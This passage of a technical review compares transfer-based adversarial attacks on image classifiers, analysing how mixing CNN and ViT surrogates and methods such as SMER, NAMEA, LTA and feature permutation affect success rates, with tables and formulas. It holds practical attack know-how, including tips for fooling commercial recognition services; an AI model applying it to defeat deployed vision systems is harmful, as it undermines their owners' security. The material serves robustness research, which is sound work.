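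Testing single surrogates from the same collection could settle the disagreement about ordinary targets. If slightly robust surrogates help and strongly robust ones hurt at attack budgets of both 4 and 16, the deciding factor is the strength of adversarial training. If every robust surrogate helps at 16 and hurts at 4, the deciding factor is the attack budget. If slightly robust surrogates help at 4 but strongly robust ones hurt, the deciding factor is probably the ratio of the attack budget to the training budget, and strongly robust surrogates should start to help at some attack budget above 4.

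## Whether simply adding the second kind of network helps

An attacker who adds a ViT to a set of CNNs has to combine gradients that may conflict at many pixels. Suppose that, for an invented three-pixel image, the gradient of a CNN's loss is (0.9, −0.2, 0.1) and the gradient of a ViT's loss is (−0.1, 0.3, 0.2). For a small step, the change in each loss is roughly the sum of each pixel's change times its gradient.

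The signs of the CNN's gradient are (+, −, +). A step of size α in those directions raises the CNN's loss by 1.2α but changes the ViT's loss by (−0.1 − 0.3 + 0.2)α = −0.2α, which makes the ViT slightly more confident of the correct label. The two gradients add up to (0.8, 0.1, 0.3), so a joint attack increases all three pixels by α. This raises the CNN's loss by 0.8α, a third less than the CNN-only step, but it also raises the ViT's loss by 0.4α.

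If the ViT's gradient is ten times smaller, it becomes (−0.01, 0.03, 0.02) and its direction is unchanged. The sum is now (0.89, −0.17, 0.12), which has the same signs as the CNN's gradient, so the attacker computes a second gradient but takes the same step that the CNN alone would have given.

Two things have to go wrong together for this to happen. Let $s$ be the shorter gradient, $l$ the longer one and $\theta$ the angle between them. If the attacker follows the sum itself instead of its signs, the loss of the model with the shorter gradient rises only when

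$$s\cdot(s+l) > 0, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \frac{\lVert s\rVert}{\lVert l\rVert} > -\cos\theta$$

In the example, the cosine is about −0.37 and the ratio of lengths is 0.40, which is just large enough for the sum to raise both losses. After the shrinking, the ratio is 0.04, which is too small. If the gradients were at right angles, the sum would raise both losses whatever the ratio, though it might raise one very little.

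Averaging works well on CNNs even though their gradients are also nearly perpendicular to one another, with an average cosine of about 0.006 in a set that Yang and colleagues attacked. Nearly perpendicular gradients alone therefore can't explain the trouble with mixed sets. Gradients that oppose each other or differ greatly in size are a better explanation.

The surrogates' gradients can easily differ in size. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is small when a model gives the correct label a probability near one, so a very confident surrogate starts with little influence. Zou and colleagues also cite earlier work that found relatively small gradients in ViTs. In the example, scaling both gradients to the same length before adding them gives the step that raises both losses, however small the ViT's gradient is.

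### Four CNNs without a transformer

A mixed set has to achieve a higher attack success rate than CNNs alone. With the four CNNs used by Wang and colleagues as surrogates, MI-FGSM succeeded 32.2% of the time against the plain ViT and 65.3% of the time against Swin.

Most of the more sophisticated methods for combining the same four CNNs barely changed the result on the ViT. SVRE, which corrects for differences between the surrogates' gradients, reached 31.5%, AdaEA 32.1% and SMER 33.0%, but CWA fell to 23.9%. In Wang and colleagues' averages over all the tested models, the equal-weight ensemble reached 66.8%, and only AdaEA did better, at 67.1%. These averages don't support their conclusion that methods of this kind outperform equal weights.

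MBA was the only attack that helped a lot, reaching 53.7% on the ViT and 82.1% on Swin. It fine-tunes the surrogates so that the attacker can sample many versions of each, which enlarges the set of surrogates instead of finding a better average of the existing ones.

### Swapping a CNN for a transformer

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2024) made the best-matched comparison in *Ensemble Diversity Facilitates Adversarial Transferability*, the paper that introduced SMER. They ran MI-FGSM on sets of three or four surrogates, with a budget of 16. The CNN targets were ResNet-50, WideResNet-50 and BiT-101, and the transformer targets were ViT-B, DeiT-B and Swin-B. The table gives average success rates in percent.

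| Surrogates | AdaEA, CNN targets | AdaEA, transformer targets | SMER, CNN targets | SMER, transformer targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, Inception-v3, BiT-50 | 76.8 | 38.9 | 87.5 | 44.0 |
| ResNet-18, Inception-v3, ViT-T | 73.0 | 60.2 | 81.9 | 69.1 |
| ResNet-18, Inception-v3, BiT-50, Inception-v4 | 78.9 | 42.9 | 91.4 | 51.6 |
| ResNet-18, Inception-v3, ViT-T, DeiT-T | 74.2 | 71.6 | 85.8 | 83.4 |

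Replacing one of three CNNs with a small ViT gained 21 to 25 points against transformers and lost 4 to 6 against CNNs. Replacing two of four CNNs gained 29 to 32 points and lost about 5. Either replacement is well worthwhile unless nearly all the likely targets are CNNs.

However, part of the gain comes from similarity between the surrogates and the targets. ViT-B is a larger version of ViT-T, and DeiT-B has the same architecture as ViT-B. When ViT-T replaced BiT-50 under SMER, success rose by 31.9 points on ViT-B and 30.7 on DeiT-B, but by only 12.7 on Swin-B, which processes the picture differently. Similarly, success fell by 10.0 points on BiT-101, which no longer had a smaller version of itself among the surrogates, but by only 2.1 on ResNet-50 and 4.8 on WideResNet-50. Against a transformer less similar to the surrogates, the gain would probably be closer to 13 points than to 30.

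Tang and colleagues left the plain ensemble out of this comparison, so the table can't show whether mixing helps without a special method. But in another test they ran a plain ensemble, which only averaged the surrogates' logits, on the last of these sets, using MI-FGSM and the same budget. Its success rates were 73.0% on ViT-B, 88.2% on DeiT-B and 53.7% on Swin-B, an average of 71.6%.

That is 20 points more than SMER with four CNNs got on the same targets. Even on Swin-B, which has no closely related model in the mixed set, the plain mixed ensemble beat four-CNN SMER by 53.7% to 49.8%. It was worse against CNNs, with 80.6% on ResNet-50 and 77.9% on BiT-101, compared with about 94% on both for four-CNN SMER. So simple averaging is enough to get a large benefit from mixing, at least with momentum.

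Small differences in these results mean little. AdaEA's success rate on Swin-B with the same mixed set is 60.5% in one of the paper's tests and 54.4% in the other, although the settings appear identical.

### Adding a transformer without removing anything

An attacker with enough memory can keep all the CNNs and add a ViT. Zou and colleagues varied the surrogates for several attacks, including AdaEA and their own, NAMEA. They used I-FGSM with a budget of 8, half what Tang and colleagues used, so the success rates are much lower. The targets were eight CNNs and nine networks that the paper calls ViTs, which include hybrids such as Visformer.

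| Surrogates | AdaEA, CNN targets | AdaEA, ViT and hybrid targets | NAMEA, CNN targets | NAMEA, ViT and hybrid targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, Inception-v3, BiT-101 | 36.1 | 11.3 | 41.8 | 13.4 |
| ResNet-18, Inception-v3, DeiT-T | 36.5 | 20.7 | 43.3 | 28.4 |
| ResNet-18, Inception-v3, BiT-101, DeiT-T | 45.0 | 25.1 | 54.1 | 34.3 |

Replacing BiT-101 with DeiT-T again helped a lot against ViTs and hybrids, and this time it did not weaken the attack against CNNs. The targets may explain the difference from the earlier study, where one of the three CNNs was a BiT model, compared with one of eight here.

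Adding DeiT-T to the three CNNs improved the attack on CNNs as well, by 8.9 points for AdaEA and 12.3 for NAMEA. This is not too surprising, because images built on ViTs usually transfer to CNNs better than images built on CNNs transfer to ViTs. A fourth CNN might also have helped, but this experiment didn't include one.

Yang and colleagues started with ResNet-101, DenseNet-161 and VGG-11 and compared adding another CNN with adding a transformer. They used the enlarged sets with SEA, their own method, which reselects surrogates at each step and averages their logits but has no mechanism for reconciling CNNs with ViTs. The rates are percentages for MI-FGSM.

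| Added surrogate | MobileNetV2 | DPN-131 | DeiT-B | PiT-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain ensemble) | 96.1 | 94.7 | 58.8 | 66.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 97.2 | 97.5 | 63.7 | 69.9 |
| DenseNet-201 | 96.9 | 97.3 | 66.9 | 73.8 |
| ViT-B | 97.1 | 95.9 | 84.4 | 77.9 |
| CaiT-S | 96.8 | 96.1 | 93.8 | 84.0 |

The first row used a different attack, so the fair comparison is between adding a CNN and adding a transformer. On average, adding a transformer did better than adding another CNN by 23.8 points on DeiT-B and 9.1 on PiT-B, but worse by 1.4 points on DPN-131 and 0.1 on MobileNetV2, both CNNs.

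The AdaEA paper had warned that very different surrogates might work against each other. Yang and colleagues conclude that this doesn't happen, since every enlarged set beat the three CNNs on every target. That conclusion is fair for the transformer targets, but success rates on the CNN targets were already so high that the test could hardly have detected any harm. The same research team created CaiT and DeiT, which may also partly explain the 93.8% success rate on DeiT-B.

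The same paper compares ensembles made up only of CNNs. A plain ensemble of a ResNet, a VGG, a DenseNet and a DPN averaged 78.5% over eight targets, compared with 73.3% for four ResNets, 65.6% for four VGGs, 76.5% for four DenseNets and 73.0% for four DPNs. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that varied surrogates transfer better in general. But against ViT-B the varied ensemble reached 59.2%, hardly more than the 58.3% of the four DenseNets. Mixing several kinds of CNN evidently helps much less against a ViT than including a transformer does.

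### Ways of combining the gradients

If simple averaging already works, a special method has to earn its extra cost. Mahmood and colleagues designed an early joint attack, SAGA (the Self-Attention Gradient Attack), to break their own defence, which chooses at random between a ViT and a BiT model. SAGA takes sign steps along a blended gradient:

$$G = \sum_{k}\alpha_k\,\nabla_x L_k \;+\; \sum_{v}\alpha_v\,\phi_v\odot\nabla_x L_v$$

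The first sum runs over the CNNs and the second over the ViTs. The map $\phi_v$ comes from the ViT's attention weights, and $\odot$ multiplies it with the gradient pixel by pixel, so the parts of the image with the most attention count for more. The coefficients $\alpha$ balance the models, so the attacker can correct for gradients of very different sizes.

SAGA's success rate on ImageNet was 91.8%, compared with the roughly 63% expected from images built on the ViT alone. One small perturbation can therefore usually fool a CNN and a ViT together. An attacker doesn't have to choose between the two families, despite the low transfer rates between them. However, SAGA had access to both target models, so this result isn't evidence of transfer.

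AdaEA also takes one joint step at a time. It adjusts each surrogate's weight according to its contribution, then filters the combined gradient to reduce disagreement. In the three-pixel example, a filter that removed every pixel where the gradients disagree would leave only the third, and the step would raise the CNN's loss by just 0.1α and the ViT's by 0.2α. AdaEA's filter needn't be that severe, but Zou and colleagues similarly argue that it steadies the attack's direction but reduces variety.

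SMER uses one surrogate at a time, as DRAP does, instead of a joint gradient. At each of the attack's ten steps, it copies the image and, if there are four surrogates, changes the copy sixteen times, in four rounds that each use every surrogate once in random order. The gradients go into a scaled running total like that of MI-FGSM, so a ViT with small gradients has as much influence as any CNN. SMER then adjusts a weight for each surrogate to raise the loss of the whole set.

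Tang and colleagues ran these methods on a mixed set of ResNet-18, Inception-v3, ViT-T and DeiT-T with a budget of 16. The next table shows average success rates in percent on five CNNs and six transformers. TI-DIM adds random resizing and blurring to the basic attack.

| Method | I-FGSM, CNNs | I-FGSM, transformers | MI-FGSM, CNNs | MI-FGSM, transformers | TI-DIM, CNNs | TI-DIM, transformers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
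| Plain ensemble | 61.7 | 55.8 | 81.8 | 78.5 | 73.0 | 45.7 |
| SVRE | 67.1 | 49.3 | 85.4 | 74.8 | 82.0 | 55.7 |
| AdaEA | 75.3 | 75.4 | 82.4 | 82.4 | 75.4 | 55.6 |
| SMER | 79.0 | 75.6 | 90.8 | 88.4 | 95.3 | 84.6 |

With I-FGSM, AdaEA beats the plain ensemble by almost 20 points against transformers, but adding momentum to the plain ensemble helps about as much. With MI-FGSM, which includes momentum, AdaEA's advantage shrinks to 0.6 points on CNNs and 3.9 on transformers, while SMER still leads by about 9 or 10 points.

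The choice of basic attack can also reverse the conclusion. When TI-DIM replaced MI-FGSM, the plain ensemble lost 33 points against transformers, while SMER lost only 4. An experiment that used only TI-DIM would therefore suggest that a mixed set needs a special method, even though the method hardly seems to matter with MI-FGSM.

The results for SVRE show why success rates against CNNs and transformers should be reported separately. With I-FGSM and MI-FGSM, SVRE did better than the plain ensemble against CNNs but worse against transformers, even though half the surrogates were transformers.

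### How NAMEA works

NAMEA is based on the idea that CNNs and ViTs rely on different parts of a picture. Zou and colleagues tested this by taking 1,000 ImageNet pictures and replacing the areas ResNet-18 pays most attention to with random noise. As they masked more of each picture, the accuracy of CNNs fell by up to 30%, but that of ViTs fell by less than 10%. They infer that ViTs probably rely more on the areas a CNN ignores.

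That is one possible reading. Mahmood and colleagues found that ViTs tolerate random noise better than ResNets do, so a ViT might instead lose less accuracy wherever the noise is. Zou and colleagues used only a CNN to choose which areas to mask. A good check would be to mask the areas that matter most to a ViT. If the first reading is right, CNNs should then lose less accuracy than ViTs.

To find the important areas, NAMEA uses Grad-CAM, a standard method for showing which parts of a picture support a network's answer. It takes one late layer of the surrogate, whose outputs form a stack of coarse maps $A^c$, and weights each map by the average effect of its values on the score of the correct class:

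$$\alpha^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial f(x)[y]}{\partial A^c[i,j]}, \qquad H(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c \alpha^c A^c\Big)$$

Here $f(x)[y]$ is the logit of the correct class and $Z$ is a scaling constant. ReLU sets negative values to zero, which leaves only the areas that support the correct label. NAMEA enlarges $H$ to the image's size and marks every pixel with a value of at least 0.6 as part of the attention area.

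At each of the ten steps of the attack, NAMEA makes two working copies of the current image. It then goes through an inner loop of sixteen rounds, with four surrogates taking turns in random order as in SMER. A round has four parts:

1. NAMEA computes the surrogate's ordinary gradient on the first copy and moves that copy by its signs.
2. It computes the surrogate's attention map for the first copy.
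3. It fills the attention area of the second copy with random noise.
4. It computes the gradient on the masked copy and moves that copy by its signs.

After sixteen rounds, NAMEA merges the last gradient from each copy:

$$g = g_{\mathrm{tr}} + g_{\mathrm{te}}\odot(1-M)$$

$g_{\mathrm{tr}}$ is the ordinary gradient, $g_{\mathrm{te}}$ is the gradient from the masked copy, and $M$ is 1 inside the attention area and 0 elsewhere. The merged gradient is the ordinary gradient inside the attention area and the sum of the two gradients outside it. NAMEA applies the merged gradient to the real image and discards both copies. With I-FGSM, both gradients come from the last surrogate used, but they belong to copies that all the surrogates have already altered.

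The formula applies no mask to the first gradient, so it covers the whole picture, although Zou and colleagues describe it as coming from the attention area. NAMEA therefore in effect gives extra influence to the areas that a surrogate would otherwise neglect. It also rescales the gradient of the masked copy, strengthening the contribution of a CNN's middle layers, which earlier work found to transfer better, and weakening the channels in a ViT with below-average gradients.

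### What NAMEA gains and what it costs

The main test used ViT-T, DeiT-T, ResNet-18 and Inception-v3 as surrogates, with a budget of 8 and the same 17 targets as before. The table gives average success rates in percent. The times are for DI-MI-FGSM, which combines DI with MI-FGSM.

| Method | I-FGSM, ViTs and hybrids | I-FGSM, CNNs | DI-MI-FGSM, ViTs and hybrids | DI-MI-FGSM, CNNs | Seconds per image |
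|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ensemble | 20.3 | 27.6 | 50.0 | 63.5 | 0.03 |
| CWA | 30.5 | 21.3 | 61.4 | 70.3 | 0.05 |
| AdaEA | 30.8 | 41.6 | 54.8 | 63.9 | 0.10 |
| SMER | 32.6 | 38.7 | 72.1 | 78.5 | 0.70 |
| NAMEA | 46.7 | 51.0 | 77.5 | 83.7 | 0.91 |

With I-FGSM, NAMEA's success rate against ViTs and hybrids was more than double the plain ensemble's and 14.1 points higher than SMER's. Against CNNs, it beat SMER by 12.3 points. With DI-MI-FGSM, its lead over SMER shrank to just over 5 points on both groups. Results varied by less than 0.6% across five repetitions of these tests, so the differences aren't due to chance in the attack itself.

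With I-FGSM, CWA beat the plain ensemble by 10 points against ViTs and hybrids but fell 6 points below it against CNNs. The success rate rose from 26.8% to 49.9% on DeiT-B but dropped from 22.7% to 12.9% on ResNet-50. CWA may have exploited weaknesses shared mainly by the two ViT surrogates. In the benchmark with four CNN surrogates, it did worse than the plain ensemble on the ViT, so it doesn't favour transformers in general. With DI-MI-FGSM, and on CIFAR-10, CWA beat the plain ensemble against both families.

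The choice of basic attack again makes a surprisingly large difference. The plain ensemble with DI-MI-FGSM did better than NAMEA with I-FGSM, at 50.0% against 46.7% on ViTs and hybrids and 63.5% against 51.0% on CNNs. The momentum and random resizing in DI-MI-FGSM add very little computation, so an attacker with a mixed set of surrogates should try them before a method as elaborate as NAMEA.

At a budget of 16, the methods are closer together. With DI-MI-FGSM, the average success rate over all 17 targets was 78.7% for the plain ensemble, 91.1% for SMER and 96.2% for NAMEA. Zou and colleagues also tested 100 adversarial images from each method on three commercial image-recognition services. NAMEA fooled each service with 3 to 5 more images than SMER did, a difference too small to show which method is better on any one service.

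### Mixing, method and computation

The results of Tang and colleagues allow a rough comparison between the effect of changing the surrogates and the effect of changing the method of combining them. Against ViT-B, DeiT-B and Swin-B with MI-FGSM, SMER averaged 51.6% with four CNNs and 83.4% with the mixed set, a gain of 31.8 points from changing the surrogates. The plain ensemble averaged 71.6% with the same mixed set, so changing the method gained 11.8 points. With this basic attack, the choice of surrogates therefore mattered far more than the method. With TI-DIM, changing the method gained about 42 points on the same set and targets, but there is no CNN-only result to show the effect of changing the surrogates.

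The effects of the attack method and the choice of surrogates also depend on each other. NAMEA's lead over AdaEA on ViTs and hybrids was only 2.1 points when all three surrogates were CNNs, but 9.2 points with DeiT-T added and 15.9 with two CNNs and two ViTs. A good method seems to make better use of a ViT surrogate but not to remove the need for one.

This counts against a strong version of the idea behind NAMEA, that the areas a CNN neglects are the key to fooling a ViT. If that were true, masking should help most when the attacker has only CNNs, because nothing else in the attack would cover those areas. But NAMEA with three CNNs still failed on 87% of its attempts against ViTs and hybrids. The neglected areas may matter, but the attacker evidently learns little from a CNN's gradient there about how a ViT uses them.

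Masking does seem to help. NAMEA's average success fell by 9.2 points without the masked gradient, 7.4 without the ordinary gradient, and 2 without the rescaling. Leaving out either gradient also removes many of the gradient computations, so those two drops reflect both the missing gradient and the reduced computation. Zou and colleagues therefore tried a version with two copies in which BSR's random shuffling and rotation replaced the masking, and it did worse than NAMEA. Masking random patches or keeping only the attention area also did worse.

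Another of their tests fits less well with the explanation based on CNNs and ViTs. NAMEA normally uses the same surrogate for both gradients in a round. It made almost no difference whether the masked gradient instead came from a surrogate of the other family, one of the same family, or a random one. Zou and colleagues attribute this to the random order, which includes every surrogate anyway. One would also expect this result if masking helps mainly by varying the image.

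The effect of computation is the hardest to separate out. The plain ensemble computes 40 gradients per image, from ten steps on four surrogates. NAMEA computes 320, plus another backward pass for each attention map. NAMEA takes about 30 times as long as the plain ensemble, and SMER about 23 times as long. Much of these methods' advantage over the plain ensemble could come from the extra computation, but it can't explain all of it, since NAMEA clearly beats SMER with only 30% more time, and CWA gained 10 points on ViTs and hybrids with little extra computation.

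None of these comparisons gives the plain ensemble as much computation as NAMEA. A fair test would scale each surrogate's gradient to the same length, average it over enough randomly altered copies of the picture to match NAMEA's 0.91 seconds, and add the results. Running this test on four CNNs and on the mixed set would show how much NAMEA's masking adds, and whether the benefit of mixing grows or shrinks with more computation.

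## Whether one model or one family can do as well as a mixture

Adding a ViT to a set of CNNs clearly helps with the standard attacks, but a better attack might make the ViT unnecessary. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, OPS fooled the plain ViT so often with ResNet-50 as the only surrogate that a mixed ensemble would have little room to do better.

This claim has a weak form and a strong one. Let $A(S,m)$ be the success rate of method $m$ with surrogates $S$. The weak claim is that a good method on one network does at least as well as a plain method on a mixture:

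$$A(\text{one},\text{good}) \ge A(\text{mixed},\text{plain})$$

The strong claim is that a good method gains almost nothing from a second architecture:

$$A(\text{mixed},\text{good}) \approx A(\text{one},\text{good})$$

The weak claim is enough for an attacker who can use only one surrogate, but the strong claim must be true for mixing to be pointless. Most studies test neither claim, because they compare a new attack with older attacks on the same surrogates.

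### Searching a generative model's latent space

*Latent Transfer Attack* (Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack, LTA, that adjusts a compressed version of a picture instead of its pixels. LTA uses the autoencoder from Stable Diffusion, an image generator. One of the autoencoder's networks, the encoder, compresses a picture into a smaller set of numbers called the latent code, and the other, the decoder, turns the code back into a picture. Because the decoder learned from natural pictures, changes to the code tend to produce smooth, coarse changes in the picture.

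At each of 150 steps, LTA decodes the code $z$ into a picture $x'$, makes four randomly resized and cropped copies $t_k(x')$, and adjusts $z$ to lower

$$-\frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=1}^{4} J\big(t_k(x'),y\big) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\big(0,\;|x'_i-x_i|-\epsilon\big)$$

$J$ is again the surrogate's loss, and $n$ is the number of pixel values. The second term penalizes values that move further than ε from the original. Every ten steps, LTA also slightly blurs the accumulated change to the code.

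The table gives success rates in percent with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. P2FA and BFA, the two strongest rivals, attack the network's internal features.

| Attack | ViT-B/16 | PiT-B | Visformer-S | Swin-T | Average of four CNNs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P2FA | 39.4 | 65.5 | 85.1 | 82.5 | 94.5 |
| BFA | 49.5 | 72.1 | 86.1 | 83.4 | 91.6 |
| LTA | 71.3 | 91.1 | 92.1 | 91.4 | 90.9 |

LTA beat the best rival by 21.8 points against ViT-B/16 but did slightly worse than both rivals against CNNs. We would expect this pattern from an attack that replaces a second architecture. But every rival also used a single CNN as its surrogate, so the result doesn't show how LTA compares with a mixed ensemble.

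The nominal budget was 16, but LTA doesn't enforce it. With $\lambda = 10$, moving every pixel value 16 levels beyond the limit would add a penalty of only $10 \times 16/255$, about 0.63. Halving the probability of the correct label gains 0.69, so the attack can improve its objective by going far over the limit. When Shaar and colleagues varied ε from 4 to 32, the average success rate stayed between 89.5% and 89.9%.

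Their image-quality measurements confirm that LTA exceeds the limit. An attack that changed every pixel value by exactly 16 levels would have a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 24.05 decibels, and no attack within the limit can score lower. LTA averaged 22.26, which corresponds to a typical change of about 20 levels, compared with about 12 for BFA. Encoding and decoding a picture without attacking it already changes it by about 13 levels. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, LTA fooled ViT-B/16 93.7% of the time, but the typical change was about 29 levels.

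People may not notice the extra distortion, because smooth changes can be less visible than noise of the same size. In a small test, eight people judged LTA's images to be unmodified 19.0% of the time, compared with 11.5% for P2FA's and 91.5% for clean images. It might therefore be fair to compare LTA with other attacks under a limit based on what people notice, but not with attacks limited to a change of 16 per pixel. A simple check would be to clip LTA's final images to that limit and test them again.

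Shaar and colleagues attribute LTA's transfer to the coarseness of its changes, but the size of the changes could also explain it. Blurring the code more strongly lowered average success from 97.8% to 82.3%, whereas it should have raised success if coarser changes simply transfer better. This doesn't settle the question, because blurring presumably also makes the changes smaller.

A newer attack that does enforce its budget succeeds less than half as often on transformers and hybrids as on CNNs. Liu, Guo and Gao (2026), in *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds*, resize the picture before computing gradients and first search for a good starting perturbation. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a budget just under 8, they added their method to GAA, the strongest of the four basic attacks in their main comparison. Average success rose from 37.1% to 65.8% on six CNNs and from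 14.0% to 28.5% on three transformers and hybrids. This study didn't include a mixed ensemble either.

### Shuffling values inside a CNN

Wu and Luo change the surrogate's internal features instead. Their feature permutation attack (FPA) rearranges the values within some of a layer's channels, the grids of outputs from its filters, before the next layer reads them:

$$\tilde{X}_k = \begin{cases}\pi(X_k) & \text{if } k \le \gamma C\\ X_k & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

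$X_k$ is channel $k$, $C$ is the number of channels, $\gamma$ is the share that FPA may shuffle, and $\pi$ is the rearrangement. FPA applies the shuffle with probability $p$ and draws a new one at each step of the attack, without changing the network's weights. The gradient flows back through that step's rearrangement, so it reaches slightly different pixels each time.

In the better version, FPA-N, each value swaps places with one of its four neighbours. Wu and Luo set $\gamma$ to 0.6 and $p$ to 0.5 and put the shuffle after the second block of ResNet-50, so about 30% of the channels change at an average step. The next table gives success rates in percent with a budget of 8. The best rival is the strongest of eight other attacks on ResNet-50 for each target. (The averages printed in the paper don't match its rows, so these are the figures for individual targets.)

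| Target | Best rival | FPA-N | FPA-N with DI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 12.1 | 25.4 | 29.7 |
| DeiT-B | 10.4 | 24.6 | 31.5 |
| Swin-B | 11.2 | 25.8 | 33.2 |
| BEiT-B | 12.1 | 26.2 | 32.1 |
| MLP-Mixer | 15.7 | 30.2 | 36.2 |
| ResMLP | 15.5 | 31.4 | 37.0 |
| gMLP | 15.7 | 30.8 | 35.9 |

FPA-N roughly doubled the best rival's success rate on every transformer and MLP target. It took 4.3 minutes for 5,000 images, compared with 4.2 for I-FGSM, so the gain doesn't come from extra computation. But even with DI, about two thirds of the images still failed to fool these targets, while the same attack fooled seven CNNs 67.6% of the time on average. Wu and Luo didn't test an ensemble, but FPA adds so little computation that an attacker could also use it on the CNNs in a mixed set.

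Wu and Luo also suggest that FPA acts as a hidden ensemble, because each step attacks a slightly different network. This fits their finding that swapping neighbours works better than long-range shuffling. If the suggestion is right, other ways of making several surrogates from one model should help too.

### Twelve classifiers from one ViT

Naseer and colleagues had an early version of this idea. A ViT such as DeiT carries an extra vector, called the class token, alongside the patches. Each block of the network updates it, and a classifier at the end turns the final version into a label. Naseer and colleagues applied that classifier after every block:

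$$F_k(x) = g\big(f_k(\cdots f_2(f_1(x)))\big), \qquad k = 1,\dots,12$$

Here $f_k$ is the $k$th block and $g$ is the final classifier. The attack combines the losses of all 12 classifiers, which takes little more computation than attacking only the last classifier because all 12 share the same blocks. Naseer and colleagues call this a self-ensemble.

However, the classifier had been trained only on the class token from the last block, and its accuracy on the tokens from each of the first six blocks was close to zero. Naseer and colleagues therefore added a small module after every block, a step they call token refinement. The module adjusts the class token with a linear layer and adds a summary of the patches computed by a convolutional block. They trained the modules for one pass through ImageNet and left the rest of the network unchanged.

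The table gives average success rates in percent for MI-FGSM with a budget of 16. The targets are three CNNs (ResNet-152, WideResNet-50 and DenseNet-201) and four transformers.

| Surrogates | CNNs | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT-B | 48.3 | 67.3 |
| DeiT-B, self-ensemble | 58.7 | 78.2 |
| DeiT-B, self-ensemble with refinement | 74.5 | 86.4 |
| Three DeiTs, plain ensemble | 66.5 | 81.8 |
| Three DeiTs, self-ensemble with refinement | 80.4 | 90.0 |

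The refined DeiT-B did better on average than a plain ensemble of three DeiTs, so one model can replace several of its own family. But the comparison included no CNN surrogate. The refined model also has an added convolutional block at each stage, so it isn't purely a transformer. These blocks might help explain why refinement gained about 16 points against CNNs and only 8 against transformers, though there was also less room for improvement against the transformers.

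### An ensemble of transformers

*ViT-EnsembleAttack* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2025) starts with four surrogates: ViT-B/16, PiT-B, Visformer-S and a distilled DeiT-B. It makes three randomized versions of each. The first drops some attention heads, the parallel units that compute self-attention. The second multiplies the attention weights by random factors, and the third blends the features in the fully connected layers with a shuffled copy of themselves.

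Too little randomness changes nothing, and too much ruins the model. Cao and colleagues used an automated search to set the amount for each version, choosing values that helped its images fool the other three original surrogates. During the attack, they weight the surrogates by

$$w_i \propto \left(\frac{L_{\max}}{L_i}\right)^2$$

where $L_i$ is the loss on surrogate $i$ and $L_{\max}$ is the largest of the four losses. A surrogate with half the largest loss gets four times the weight, so the attack concentrates on the models it has fooled least.

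With MI-FGSM and a budget of 16, this attack fooled four ordinary CNNs 94.6% of the time on average. SMER reached 86.6% with the same surrogates, and the plain ensemble 63.6%. (The paper also lists a hybrid target, but its figures equal the average of the seven CNN targets in every row, so they probably aren't separate measurements.)

These are high rates for an attack without a CNN surrogate, and dSVA also transferred well to CNNs from ViTs alone. But Visformer-S is a hybrid, and the distilled DeiT learned partly by copying a CNN, so the set might already have some of the benefits of a mixture. Cao and colleagues didn't make the direct comparison of replacing one or two of the four models with a ResNet.

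The new attack also used a step size three times that of the attacks it was compared with. Over all four basic attacks and all the CNN targets, tripling the step size raised the plain ensemble's average from 48.1% to 65.5%. The new attack averaged 88.3% with the larger step and 81.0% without it, compared with about 71% for SMER. So the new attack still seems to be better, though the unequal step sizes exaggerate its advantage. It took about seven times as long as the plain ensemble and about a third as long as SMER, not counting a one-time 40-minute search.

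### Checkpoints from one training run

The only direct comparison with a mixed ensemble is in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability with Checkpoints of a Single Model's Training*, by Li, He and colleagues. They trained a ResNet-18 for 100 epochs, saved copies (checkpoints) during training, and attacked many of them together. They hypothesise that a network first learns patterns that most networks use, and later details specific to its own design and training images.

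To find the useful checkpoints, they measure the gap $G_t$ between a checkpoint's accuracy on training pictures and on new ones. A large gap means that the network has overfitted. Each checkpoint gets the score

$$p_t = \frac{e^{-G_t}}{\sum_j e^{-G_j}}$$

and the attack takes the highest-scoring ones until their scores add up to 98%, leaving out any with less than 60% of the final accuracy. This choice matters, since checkpoints picked uniformly at random lowered average success from 89.1% to 80.8% on CNNs and from 33.3% to 27.8% on transformers.

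The mixed set contained ResNet-18, Inception-v3, ViT-T and DeiT-T. All attacks used I-FGSM with a budget of 16. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Surrogates | Models per step | Four CNNs | ViT-B | DeiT-B | Swin-B | PiT-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed set, plain ensemble | 4 | 52.4 | 38.3 | 59.2 | 21.9 | 30.8 |
| ResNet-18 checkpoints | 4 | 82.1 | 20.2 | 33.0 | 21.3 | 32.5 |
| ResNet-18 checkpoints | all selected | 89.1 | 26.0 | 41.4 | 26.8 | 39.1 |
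| ViT-T checkpoints | all selected | 40.7 | 49.8 | 78.8 | 22.3 | 32.5 |
| ResNet-18 and ViT-T checkpoints | all selected | 91.1 | 60.2 | 84.1 | 45.1 | 57.8 |

When both attacks used four models per step, the ResNet-18 checkpoints did far better than the mixed set against CNNs and worse on average against transformers. The mixed set led clearly only on ViT-B and DeiT-B, which are larger versions of two of its surrogates. The two attacks were about equal on Swin-B and PiT-B, which have no smaller version in the set. The weak claim therefore holds fairly well in this test, except where the mixed set contains a close match for the target.

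The evidence is against the strong claim that one family can do as well as a mixture. Adding ViT-T checkpoints to ResNet-18 checkpoints raised average success against transformers from 33.3% to 61.8%, with gains of more than 18 points even against Swin-B and PiT-B. The combined set also contained more checkpoints, but that can't account for much of the gain, because going from four ResNet-18 checkpoints per step to all of them added only 6.5 points against transformers.

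Mixing architectures didn't help every method. When Li and colleagues used LGV to make variants of the same two networks, adding the ViT-T variants left the success rate against transformers at about 29% and lowered it against CNNs from 85.2% to 71.8%.

The matched comparison still gives the checkpoints an advantage, because the attack picks four of them at random at each step from a pool of perhaps 40. Over ten steps it uses about 26 different models, while the mixed ensemble uses the same four throughout. Yang and colleagues found that changing the surrogates at every step helps a lot by itself. Li and colleagues also ran the mixed ensemble without momentum. Momentum helped the same set a great deal in tests by Tang and colleagues, and it helps the checkpoints too.

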